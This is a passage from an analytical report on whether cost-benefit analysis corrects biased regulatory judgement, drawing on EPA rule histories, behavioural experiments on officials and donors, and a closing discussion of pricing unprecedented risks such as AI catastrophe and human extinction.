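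Something like this may have happened to an EPA rule that limited mercury from power plants at a cost of $9.6 billion. The agency priced only one benefit of reducing mercury, the avoided harm to children whose mothers ate contaminated fish during pregnancy, and put it at about $5 million. It discussed memory loss, heart disease and damage to wildlife at length but gave none of them a dollar value. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA for ignoring costs when it decided to regulate, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was not rational to impose billions of dollars in costs "in return for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". Masur and Posner think the rule failed because of the missing values. Scalia's comparison also left out the tens of billions of dollars in benefits that the EPA expected from removing soot with the same equipment, but the agency had not relied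 on those benefits when it decided to regulate.

In Masur and Posner's own table, 36 of the rules that agencies issued have a figure for costs and none for benefits, so a missing number doesn't always stop a rule. None of the 36 would have passed if officials had counted the benefits as zero. But the sample contains only rules that agencies issued, so it can't show how many they weakened or dropped because the benefits were hard to price. Masur and Posner suspect that some agencies use unpriced benefits to excuse bad rules and that others regulate too little because they haven't counted everything.

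Sunstein answers that analysts should describe unpriced effects in words and that officials should give them equal weight. Masur and Posner want numbers instead. They would let agency staff make a reasoned guess if the agency states it openly, sets up a way to test it once the rule is in force, and revises it when evidence arrives. They mention a rule on prison rape that costs $468.5 million a year. The Justice Department had a dollar value for each rape prevented but declined to estimate how many the rule would prevent. An official can still use the annual cost and the value per rape prevented to do the break-even calculation described earlier.

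### Arsenic in drinking water

When analysts put a price on every benefit, the total can depend heavily on their assumptions. In January 2001 the EPA cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. It estimated the costs at $210 million a year and the benefits at between $140 million and $198 million, and relied on benefits it had not priced to make up the difference. Jason Burnett and Hahn, using other assumptions, put the benefits at only $23 million. In *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (2002), Sunstein concluded that reasonable assumptions could put them anywhere from $13 million to $3.4 billion, or from about a sixteenth of the cost to about sixteen times the cost.

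Sinden explains why the estimates differed so much. The studies that linked arsenic to cancer involved higher doses than most Americans drink, so toxicologists had to extrapolate to lower doses, and they could defend several dose-response curves. The EPA had usable data only for bladder and lung cancer, although it suspected that arsenic caused at least five other kinds. To account for these, Burnett and Hahn reasoned that the true number of deaths might be one to four times the EPA's estimate, and they doubled the estimate because that "seemed reasonable". Sunstein thought this choice was arbitrary.

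The value of preventing a death was just as uncertain. More than two dozen studies of wages in risky jobs gave values from $0.7 million to $16.3 million, and the EPA used the average, $6.1 million. For a non-fatal cancer it used $607,000, taken from a survey that asked people in a shopping mall what they would pay to avoid chronic bronchitis. The EPA did not discount future deaths, but Burnett and Hahn discounted them at 7 per cent, which reduced the value of each from $6.1 million to $1.1 million. That reduction implies a delay of about 25 years. Over the same delay, a rate of 3 per cent, which Sunstein considered reasonable, gives about $2.9 million.

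Sinden concludes that an analysis like this can't restrain anyone. An official frightened by a news story can choose assumptions from the high end, a water company can choose them from the low end, and both will have respectable calculations. Sunstein accepts that the analysis could not settle the decision, but says it informed the people making it by showing where the uncertainty came from and which choices depended on values. Sinden answers that Sunstein showed this, not the EPA. The EPA had published a range whose top was only 1.4 times its bottom, and an analyst whose job is to compare two totals has a strong incentive to keep the range narrow.

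The rule's later history supports Sinden, because the cost-benefit analysis was compatible with both suspending the rule and restoring it. The Bush administration suspended it two months after the EPA issued it and restored the same limit seven months later. Sinden attributes the reversal to public outcry, although new data had also begun to suggest higher benefits.

Most analyses are probably less inconclusive than this one, because Sunstein chose a rule that people were already fighting over. Masur and Posner describe the opposite case. The EPA estimated that its rule on greenhouse gases from power plants would have net benefits of $49 billion to $84 billion in 2030, without counting the value of reducing several other pollutants. Including that value could only have strengthened the case for the rule, though it might also have justified a stricter one.

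### Rules that no agency proposes

Cost-benefit analysis can correct the neglect of a risk only if someone analyzes that risk. OIRA reviews rules after agencies have drafted them, and Bagley and Revesz argue in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State* (2006) that this makes the review a "one-way ratchet". OIRA can send back a draft whose costs exceed its benefits, but it generally lets a weak draft through even when a stricter version would do more good. If an agency ignores a danger altogether, there is usually no draft to review.

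Critics cite a 2003 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that seventeen rules changed significantly during OIRA's review in a one-year period, fourteen of them from the EPA. The agency dropped or delayed provisions in six of the EPA rules and moved to cheaper alternatives in four, and three went back for new calculations. None became stricter. That alone doesn't prove a bias, since the drafts might all have been too strict. But the law professor David Driesen, who examined the same rules, concluded that OIRA never pushed for a stricter rule even when the benefits far outweighed the costs.

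Agencies also adapt to the objections they expect from OIRA. The Department of Transportation has refused to propose some kinds of provision because it knows that OIRA will object. Bagley and Revesz say OIRA is less strict when an agency wants to loosen a rule. In 2002, for example, the EPA made it easier for old power plants and factories to renovate without installing modern pollution controls. OIRA asked for a fuller cost-benefit analysis but accepted the EPA's reply that there were gaps in its data.

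Sunstein's claim that cost-benefit analysis works in both directions faces a serious problem, because alarm tends to produce draft rules for OIRA to examine, while neglect produces no document at all. Bagley and Revesz don't blame the method itself and want it to remain central to a reformed system of review. The Center for Progressive Reform, which is critical of OIRA, also grants that central review need not be biased against regulation. It cites John Graham, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush and sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to act.

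In one of the earliest letters, in September 2001, Graham pressed the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule requiring companies to list trans fat on food labels. Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, which people badly underestimate as a cause of death, and it had never caused much public alarm. The agency issued the rule in July 2003, and the labels became compulsory in 2006. So a White House office that looked at expected deaths did push an agency to act on a large, undramatic risk. However, the agency had already proposed the rule in 1999, and Graham's letter only sped it up. He also sent the letters by choice, and an administrator with less interest in new rules could stop writing them.

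### Biases of officials and analysts

The people who write and review these analyses can have the same biases as the public. Sunstein, in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, grants that strong emotions in an agency, or "cognition itself", may cause it to make mistakes. Some economists and lawyers have built a field called behavioural public choice, which applies the psychology of error to governments.

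Cooper (2012), in *Behavioral Economics and Biased Regulators*, expects officials, like everyone else, to overreact to recent and memorable events. He also thinks their position inclines them towards intervention. An issue usually reaches a senior official because staff or politicians want something done about it, so the first evidence she sees favours action, and she may read later evidence as confirming it. Cooper argues that experience corrects such errors less well in government than in business, because a company that keeps making mistakes may fail, while an agency's reputation often depends on how active it looks. He applies laboratory findings to regulators without testing regulators themselves, and his conclusion that they intervene too much is the opposite of what Bagley and Revesz infer from OIRA's record.

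In *Energy efficiency, risk and uncertainty, and behavioral public choice*, the economist Ted Gayer (2015) describes work with W. Kip Viscusi that looked for these biases in actual policy. In one result that favours expertise, judges surveyed about causes of death overestimated small risks and underestimated large ones, but by less than the general public did.

Gayer and Viscusi found worse errors in how the EPA estimates risk at hazardous waste sites. The agency multiplies several quantities, such as the concentration of a chemical and how often people are exposed to it, and takes a high value for each. Gayer supposes that there are four quantities and that the agency uses the 95th percentile of each, a value that the true figure has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. He puts the chance that the true risk is as high as the resulting estimate at 0.0006 per cent. That is too low, because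 it is the chance that all four quantities exceed their chosen values (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), and the true risk can also reach the estimate when a very high value of one quantity makes up for a middling value of another. If the four are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves of equal width, the chance is about 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000, so the estimate is still extreme.

An agency may deliberately choose high values to be safe, but an analyst who multiplies such an estimate by a population will exaggerate the benefits of a clean-up. At waste sites the EPA also left out how many people were exposed. Gayer retells a case that Breyer heard as a judge, about a site that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. The dispute was over spending another $9.3 million to raise that to 245 days. The site was a swamp, and no children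 played there. A cost-benefit analysis would have avoided this mistake by counting the people exposed.

In Gayer's other example, the analysis itself introduced the bias. When US agencies set efficiency standards for cars and appliances, they counted the money that buyers would save on fuel and electricity as a benefit. Buyers could already have chosen the efficient models, so the agencies were assuming that people who didn't were making a mistake. Correcting these presumed mistakes accounted for 87 per cent of the estimated benefits for passenger cars and 70 per cent for room air conditioners. Gayer objects that the agencies gave little or no evidence for the assumption. When their engineering models disagreed with people's choices, they concluded that the people were wrong without considering that the models might be. Gayer could calculate these percentages only because the agencies had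 published their benefits item by item, which made the assumption easy to attack but didn't stop the agencies from relying on it.

### Forecasts that miss in a consistent direction

The engineering models had been wrong before. Gayer cites a study which found that homeowners who insulated their attics saved less than engineers and manufacturers had promised. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester reported a similar pattern in public investments such as dams, roads and railways. On average, planners had underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many projects, but these errors make projects in general look better than they are.

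Forecasts of a regulation's cost seem to err the other way. Masur and Posner note that regulators sometimes overestimate the cost because they don't foresee the cheaper technology that companies will develop in response. Driesen considers this a major weakness of cost-benefit analysis, which treats costs as fixed when regulation itself tends to lower them. Sunstein accepts the observation but sees it as a reason to distrust current cost figures, not to abandon the method.

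His reply works if someone can measure the error and adjust for it. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend doing this for construction, by correcting each new forecast according to how far forecasts for similar projects have missed. Planners can make this correction because they have records of many finished bridges and railways. For a regulation, someone has to find out afterward what it cost and how many people it helped, and Masur and Posner want agencies to plan for that check when they issue the rule.

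## Experiments on whether calculation corrects judgement

Sunstein's case depends on planners deciding better with a forecast than without one. Records of finished bridges can show how far forecasts missed, but not whether having them improved decisions. Experimenters can test part of this by giving a calculation to some people but not others and comparing their choices.

### How US officials value a programme's impact

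The experiment closest to a regulator's work is in Toma and Bell (2022), *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. They recruited 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies, mostly in senior posts, whose jobs involved producing evidence about programmes or acting on it. Each official read descriptions of six invented programmes, such as one that cared for people with Alzheimer's disease. Each description gave the number of people reached, how long the effect lasted, and whether the programme changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it. The official then chose the highest cost at which the programme would be worth funding, from a list running from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

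Toma and Bell combined the three features into one measure of impact, the person-years of benefit. Suppose a campaign reaches 1 million people, and its advertisement persuades an extra 10 per cent of them to click on a link. If 1 in 100 of those people joins a health group for a year, the campaign produces 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years. The researchers varied the features at random, and the best version of a programme had 1,000 times the impact of the worst.

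The officials' valuations rose far more slowly than that. Toma and Bell put the elasticity, the percentage rise in value for each 1 per cent rise in impact, at 0.33. At that rate, officials value a programme with ten times the impact a little over twice as highly, and one with 1,000 times the impact about ten times as highly. The law students in Sunstein's arsenic experiment offered 2.1 times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, also an elasticity of 0.33. The exact match is probably chance, since the tasks were different, but professional experience clearly hadn't removed the problem.

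Toma and Bell then tried two aids. One put two versions of a programme side by side on the screen. The other, a calculator, showed the yearly cost per person helped next to each possible price. The calculator added no information, because officials could have worked out the same figure from the description. Toma and Bell repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public and also tested the two aids together.

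| What people saw | Elasticity, officials | Elasticity, public |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Calculator | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Side-by-side screen | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Both aids | not tested | 0.60 |

With either aid, officials valued a programme with ten times the impact between three and four times as highly, instead of about twice.

Officials may care about things other than impact, such as the credit for launching something new. But a settled preference shouldn't change when the same facts appear on screen in a different layout. Toma and Bell also asked another 250 members of the public how much a programme's value should rise when its impact rises tenfold. The median answer was ten times, which conflicts with the pattern in the public's own valuations. By Sunstein's full-information test, much of the compression therefore looks like error.

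The aids narrowed the gap between the officials' answers and a one-for-one response without putting a price on the benefits. This partly supports Christiansen's view that officials can use measurements of a rule's effects without converting them into dollars. But the aids closed less than half of the gap. A full cost-benefit analysis closes the rest by multiplying, but the experiment can't show whether officials would have accepted a dollar total for the benefits, because none of them saw one.

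Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value that officials gave to weak programmes. Toma and Bell's estimates imply that the side-by-side screen cut the value given to the weakest programmes by roughly 85 per cent, and that the calculator cut it by more than half. They report that officials gave the strongest programmes nearly the same value with or without an aid. The side-by-side screen made officials notice which of the two programmes was better, but they distinguished much less among the three weaker grades of programme.

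The aids had no lasting effect. Officials who had used one were no more sensitive to impact on later screens without it. Similarly, explaining their bias to the subjects of Lichtenstein's team did not help them. Toma and Bell therefore recommend putting the aids into the documents that officials read rather than relying on training. This fits Sunstein's preference for a procedure that requires the calculation every time.

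The researchers invited 1,469 officials and only 13 per cent completed the survey, so the sample probably leans towards people who like evidence. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers told officials to assume that each programme would run exactly as described, whereas in a case like the arsenic rule the benefit figures are themselves in dispute. Toma and Bell also warn that decision aids make people give more weight to whatever the designer displays. They found weak evidence of this for the duration of an effect, which seemed to gain influence even in programmes where it mattered less.

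### Named victims and statistical ones

Sunstein wants cost-benefit analysis to raise concern for undramatic harms as well as reduce panic. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran four experiments that give him reason to worry about the first aim. They paid people around a university in Pennsylvania $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Others gave figures about hunger in Africa, such as the 3 million children short of food in Malawi.

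In the first experiment, with 121 people, half of the letters began with a short lesson on how people react more strongly to a specific person in trouble than to statistics. Its example was an American toddler who fell down a well and received over $700,000 in donations.

| Letter | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

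The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave Rokia less. Small and colleagues worried that donors might have read "more strongly" as "too strongly" and tried to please the experimenters, so they ran a second experiment with 99 people and told half of them that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference.

A third experiment dropped the lesson and printed the statistics alongside Rokia's story. The 159 donors gave an average of $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone and $1.43 for the two together. In the fourth, 165 people first answered either arithmetic questions, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet a minute, or questions about their feelings. Those who had done the arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those who had thought about feelings, but the exercise made no difference to gifts prompted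 by statistics. The arithmetic had nothing to do with hunger, so it is hard to attribute the smaller gifts to donors learning that their money would meet only a tiny part of the need.

Small and colleagues conclude that deliberate thought can weaken sympathy but does little to create it where it is absent. *Thinking, good and bad?* (2022) similarly reports that deliberation lowered people's overall willingness to help, and that people who deliberated did not give significantly more to a group than to a single victim.

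The original gap between named and statistical victims may be unreliable, however. The entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. In the 2006 experiment, the difference between Rokia and the statistics accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in donations. Maier's team estimated it at zero, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat, with 2,003 Americans, of a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, it found no evidence that people would contribute more to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. If a named child attracts no extra money, there is little extra giving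 for calculation to reduce, and the 2006 finding is much weaker.

Even if the finding holds, it has limited bearing on regulation. The donors were spending their own money, and nobody told them what helping a statistical victim was worth. A cost-benefit analysis supplies that value, which is the same for an unknown stroke victim as for a child in the news. It can therefore give neglected deaths more weight without changing anyone's feelings, provided that officials act on the total.

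### Judging cases together and apart

Toma and Bell took the idea of a side-by-side screen from earlier research on joint and separate evaluation, the terms used in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999). In joint evaluation a person compares several options at once, and in separate evaluation she sees each option alone. Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Ilana Ritov studied the legal side of this subject, and their theory explains why comparison might help people notice a serious harm they would otherwise overlook.

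In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) argue that people judge a case against others of the same kind. Someone who hears only about threatened dolphins probably compares them with other animals, and someone who hears only about skin cancer among farm workers compares it with other diseases. A cause can therefore seem important because it ranks high in a minor category. The researchers predicted that comparing the two cases directly would make people notice the difference between the categories and place more value on the graver harm.

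The researchers recruited 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas. Each person judged one legal case and one public cause in isolation, then compared each with another from a different category. One pair of legal cases involved a child hurt after a safety cap failed and a company that sold repainted cars as new. One pair of causes was detecting skin cancer in farm workers and protecting dolphins' breeding grounds. Some people answered in dollars and others on rating scales. The researchers report that comparison shifted judgements of both the legal cases and the public causes, and they call these results judgement reversals. The order of the questions is a limitation, because people had committed to one figure before comparing.

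In an earlier study by the same researchers, people from different social groups largely agreed on how outrageous a company's behaviour was and how severely it deserved punishment. They agreed much less on a sum of money, because their moral views didn't determine whether strong disapproval meant $100,000 or $1 million. Discussion in mock juries didn't fix this. Juries that heard the same case sometimes set punitive damages that differed by a factor of 100 or more, and discussion tended to push the awards up. Officials who only talk a risk over may have the same difficulty converting their judgement into dollars. An agreed value per death at least gives them all the same conversion rate.

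However, a review of a single rule isn't a joint evaluation. An analysis of the water rule compares its costs and benefits but doesn't cover radon or any other hazard where the money might do more good. Sunstein and colleagues say that the lack of comparison across categories partly explains why American rules imply such different costs per life saved. Toma and Bell suggest that officials should set a day to decide on several programmes together. For regulation, that would mean comparing possible rules across agencies, including rules that nobody has drafted.

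Comparing options can also mislead. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concedes that the experiments leave open whether people judge reliably either when they see options separately or when they see them together. An official comparing two clean-up plans may spend heavily on a difference in water clarity that no resident would notice.

Comparing victims does not always increase concern for them. Small and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kogut and Ritov asked some people to give to a single victim, some to give to a group, and some to give to either or both. People who saw only one request gave more to the single victim than to the group. People who saw both gave similar amounts to each, but fewer of them gave anything and their average gift was smaller. However, an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues is evidence that reflection can increase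 concern for unpopular victims, at least among people whose principles already favour helping them. People decided who deserved subsidized AIDS drugs, some of them while doing a distracting task. Distracted liberals were less willing to help patients they blamed for catching the disease, but liberals who could think undisturbed helped those patients as much as other patients.

Across these experiments, calculation lowers people's valuation of weak or vivid causes more reliably than it raises their valuation of neglected ones. In a department with a fixed budget, this could be enough to help neglected causes, because money refused to a weak programme is available for a strong one. Regulation has no such shared budget. If OIRA blocks a wasteful rule on a chemical, the companies keep the money they would have spent complying, and none of it goes to preventing strokes. Correcting exaggerated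 estimates of harm is therefore not enough to fulfil Sunstein's hope that analysis will direct attention to neglected harms.

### Numbers on subjects that divide people

Most of the programmes Toma and Bell described, such as care for Alzheimer's patients, are not divisive. On those programmes, members of the public who scored higher on a four-question arithmetic test responded more to impact. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues found that skill with numbers has a different effect when the subject is disputed.

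"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" reports an experiment in which 1,111 American adults interpreted tables of invented results. Some saw a trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The large number 223 makes the cream look effective, but 75 per cent of its users improved, against 84 per cent of the others. More numerate participants were more likely to reach the right answer. Other participants saw the same figures labelled as crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. In this version, numerate participants did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and they were much less likely to look further when the quick, wrong reading suited them. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more about the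 gun figures than the least numerate did.

The participants had to do the arithmetic themselves. A finished cost-benefit analysis would have given them the figures, 75 and 84 per cent, and might have prevented this particular mistake. But a skilled reader who dislikes an analysis's conclusion can search its assumptions for faults, and accept a conclusion they like without checking.

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), gave a similar test to staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. The staff interpreted data less accurately when the subject was the minimum wage than when it was a skin cream, and their mistakes tended to follow their political views. Their choices also changed when the researchers described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. In a further experiment the staff discussed a problem together, and the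 researchers concluded that discussion might reduce some of these biases. This result is more hopeful than that of the mock juries, perhaps because there is a right way to read a table but no single right punishment. Elected politicians may be harder to correct, since Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* (2020), found them more resistant to debiasing than the general public.

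### From a survey to an agency's decision

Toma and Bell list reasons why real decisions might respond to impact more or less than their survey answers did. Officials can spend months learning about a programme and they decide with colleagues, which could make them respond more. But the survey put the relevant facts in three bullet points, and the documents officials work from rarely do. These experiments also leave out political pressure, such as calls from senators or having to explain to frightened residents why their risk scored low.

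Hjort and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), told some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Evidence can therefore change what a government does, not only what an official writes in a survey. But the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and they brought in money. Sunstein's claim also requires officials to refuse a popular measure when its costs exceed its benefits.

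Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers were initially too optimistic about a programme and revised their views when they saw evidence, but then showed less demand for further experiments. If cost-benefit analysis has the same effect, an agency free to choose might stop commissioning analyses after a few embarrassing results, which is an argument for making the analyses compulsory.

*What policymakers want* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants compare two programmes and say which, if either, they would recommend for pilot testing or implementation. Recommending a programme is closer to an official act than giving a dollar value. The researchers vary the size and type of the evaluation behind each programme, and whether the description mentions cost. This design can separate the effect of a cost figure from the effect of good evidence, which Toma and Bell's calculator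 combined. It still records what participants would recommend, not what an agency does afterwards. Rao writes that nobody had yet rigorously studied how the results of programme evaluations relate to governments' spending decisions.

### A direct test

None of the experiments above compared real regulatory decisions made with and without a cost-benefit analysis. To settle the question, a study would have to include neglected risks, which seldom reach OIRA as draft rules. Researchers could list hazards, some drawn from the news and others from mortality statistics, with a possible measure against each. An outside team would prepare and seal a full analysis of every measure, and a lottery would determine which analyses the agencies received. For the remaining measures, officials would get the underlying scientific studies without total costs and benefits. Officials would decide on every measure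 in the usual way, with lobbyists, reporters and members of Congress free to press them.

If Sunstein is right, officials given the analysis would reject more of the measures that cost too much for what they achieve, and adopt more of the worthwhile measures against hazards that nobody is talking about. If they only rejected more, the review would just be holding back regulation, as Bagley and Revesz suspect. Officials who follow an analysis will always score well by its own figures, so the researchers couldn't use the sealed analyses alone to judge which decisions were better. They would have to estimate, years later, what each measure had cost and how many people it had helped.

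A study comparing agencies' decisions with and without cost-benefit analysis would be slow. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 116 worthwhile measures, half with the analysis and half without, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 75 per cent in the share that agencies adopt. Masur and Posner found only 106 major rules of any kind in four years. Officials might also apply reasoning they learned from the analyses to the measures without one, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

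A cheaper study could use the $100 million threshold in Executive Order 12866. Agencies must analyze rules with estimated effects just above the threshold more thoroughly than rules just below it, and the two groups should otherwise be similar. Researchers could compare how often agencies weakened, tightened or dropped rules in each group. But agencies estimate the effects of their own rules and may keep some just under $100 million to avoid the extra work, so the groups might differ from the start. The comparison would also cover only rules that agencies had already decided to write.

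## What the corrective loses when a harm has never happened

The studies proposed above would require counting, years later, how many people each measure had helped. Nobody can do that for a harm that has never happened. An analyst reviewing a measure against such a harm in advance has a similar problem, because she can look up how many Americans die each year of botulism or stroke but not how many die of AI catastrophe. The psychological case for cost-benefit analysis then depends on how many of Sunstein's corrections work without death counts.

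### Which corrections need a record

*Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* lists six problems that Sunstein expects the method to correct. The last column of the table is this report's addition and follows from what an analyst has to know to make each correction.

| Problem | What the analysis supplies | Without a record of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mental shortcuts such as availability | Statistics in place of memorable cases | Mostly lost |
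| Cascades | Evidence independent of what others believe | Mostly lost |
| Overlooked costs | An estimate of what the measure costs | Mostly kept |
| Overlooked side effects | A list of further effects and their sizes | List kept, some sizes lost |
| Cases judged in isolation | A comparison with other uses of the money | Partly kept |
| Strong emotion | Harm multiplied by its probability | Size kept, probability lost |

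Suppose a government fears an AI catastrophe and wants the developers of the most capable models to pay outside experts to test each model before release, at a cost of $2 billion a year. An analyst would normally start by replacing frightening stories with figures. A blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analyis*, points out that several of Sunstein's corrections are mainly addition and subtraction, while the one for availability relies on less vivid but more informative evidence. Without such evidence, the analyst has to ask experts or imagine for herself how the disaster might happen. Availability bias can then return, because experts too may judge a scenario likelier when they can easily picture it.

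An analysis interrupts a cascade by giving people evidence that doesn't depend on their neighbours' opinions. Without a record of past harm, the analyst can still trace each figure to its source, which is worth doing because a number can spread in much the same way as an alarm. The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction in its model. The Global Priorities Project later reported the figure as an estimate and said that, if it was correct, the average person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car accident. Tracing the figure exposes the mistake but doesn't produce a better estimate.

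The cost of the testing rule is easier to estimate, because the government can ask testing firms for prices and look at what aircraft makers spend on comparable checks. Forgone benefits are harder to estimate. If testing delays a model that would have helped chemists find a medicine, patients lose something, but nobody has a record of what such a model achieves.

Because costs are easy to count, cost-benefit analysis could make a decision worse by correcting people's neglect of costs while leaving their view of the harm unchanged. If the analyst can price the tests but not the catastrophe, an official sees $2 billion on one side and a few paragraphs of prose on the other. Masur and Posner found that 36 of the rules they examined had quantified costs but no quantified benefits, and Scalia's opinion on mercury suggests how a judge may read such a comparison.

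Precautions also create risks, as Sunstein (2005) argues in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*. Developers might respond to the testing rule by moving abroad or by keeping untested models for their own use. An analyst can identify these responses from the companies' incentives, and can estimate some of them from how other industries reacted to regulation. But she can't measure how much a move abroad would change the chance of catastrophe, which may be the most important side effect.

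The same gap makes it hard to compare the rule with other uses of the money. At $10 million per death, a $2 billion road safety programme has to prevent 200 deaths to pass, and an engineer can say roughly whether it will. The analyst has no such figure for the AI rule. She can still look at other catastrophes, which people worried about AI may have forgotten, an oversight the law professor Jonathan Wiener warned about in slides for an OECD conference. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, noted that the number of scenarios grows as one considers smaller probabilities. His list included an asteroid strike, a black hole and contamination brought back from space.

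When a harm has never happened, cost-benefit analysis can only partly correct for strong emotion. For AI catastrophe, unlike the contaminated water, the analyst has no measured probability, so she can't tell a frightened official that he is treating a 1 in a million risk as if it were 1 in 100. She can only ask him to be consistent by assigning the rule a tenth of the benefit when he assumes a tenth of the probability.

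Cost-benefit analysis can multiply by the size of a harm even if the harm has never happened. This corrects scope insensitivity, the habit of valuing a large harm little more than a small one of the same kind. If a rule reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill 8 billion people and the chance of one that would kill 80 million by the same amount, the first reduction is worth a hundred times as much as the second, even when nobody knows what that amount is.

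*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes the multiplication further by including future generations. It assumes that, without extinction, a population of 10 billion would live on Earth for the next 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and concludes that extinction would lose about 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. This figure relies on the record of how long species survive, and on the judgement that people who don't yet exist count as much as people who do. An analyst who leaves out future people gets a far smaller loss, and she can't be proved wrong with statistics.

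### Which way people err about harms they haven't seen

The missing probability would matter less if people reliably exaggerated unseen harms, or reliably ignored them, because officials could then adjust in a known direction. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that the direction depends on how people learn about a risk. They had 100 students in Israel make a series of choices between two gambles, for small real payments. Half of the students read the odds, while the other half had to learn them by clicking two buttons that each showed one random result per click, as many times as they liked and for free, before choosing.

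In one problem, which resembles a decision about insurance, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent accepted it, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned by clicking. Twelve of the 25 students in the clicking group had seen the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve gambled, compared with six of the other thirteen.

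Students who clicked stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks across the two buttons. A rare event tends to turn up less often in small samples than its probability implies, and this happened to the students 78 per cent of the time. They also gave more weight to recent results. The average payoff in the second half of their clicks predicted 75 per cent of their choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. People who let their flood insurance lapse after several dry years may also be relying on too few observations and giving too much weight to recent ones.

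These gambles were for small sums, and Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20 per cent or less as rare. Catastrophes are much rarer. But the rarest event in the experiment, a 2.5 per cent chance of winning 32 points, produced a gap as large as any other. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent chose that gamble over a safer one with a slightly lower average payoff, compared with only 12 per cent of those who clicked.

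People guided only by experience would pay too little attention to a disaster that has never occurred. *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), from Arithmetic of Compassion, a project on how people respond to mass suffering, takes this view of human extinction. It quotes Walsh, who writes that people "privilege emotional memories over hard numbers", and adds that nobody has an emotional memory of extinction.

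But people also hear about dangers from others, and the students who read the odds acted as if rare events were more likely than they were. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016), Barron, Leider and Stack found that describing the odds to people who already had some experience of a gamble made rare events influence their choices more, especially when they had little experience. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so a description of one could strongly affect anyone who pays attention to it.

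Wiener thinks neglect is the usual result. He calls it the "tragedy of the uncommons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people exhaust a shared resource because each gains from using it. Societies sometimes learn from experience to manage a shared pasture, but not from a disaster that happens only once. Two charts in his slides compare public and expert concern. In the first, the public worries more than experts do about unusual but memorable risks, the pattern Sunstein complains about. In the second, experts worry more than the public does about extreme risks with no memorable example. Wiener put a question mark after the second chart's title and gave no survey figures to support the chart.

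Wiener gives several reasons for neglect besides the lack of a memorable event. People become numb when the number of victims is enormous, and politicians get little credit for preventing something that might not have happened in their term. The threat of punishment is also weaker, because a company can expect a bailout or may not survive the disaster it causes. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture by Wiener, reports his view that the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for precaution than uncertainty is. A government that allows a doubtful food additive can withdraw it once people fall ill, but after human extinction nobody would be left to correct the policy.

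This argument supports acting before a disaster, but not against every imaginable one. Wiener says a society shouldn't become obsessed with uncommon risks, and that a measure against one catastrophe can raise the chance of another. He wants offices such as OIRA to send back wasteful rules and prompt agencies to act on uncommon risks. Graham's letter on trans fat was a prompt of this kind, but he could cite heart disease statistics.

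### What a quiet record can rule out

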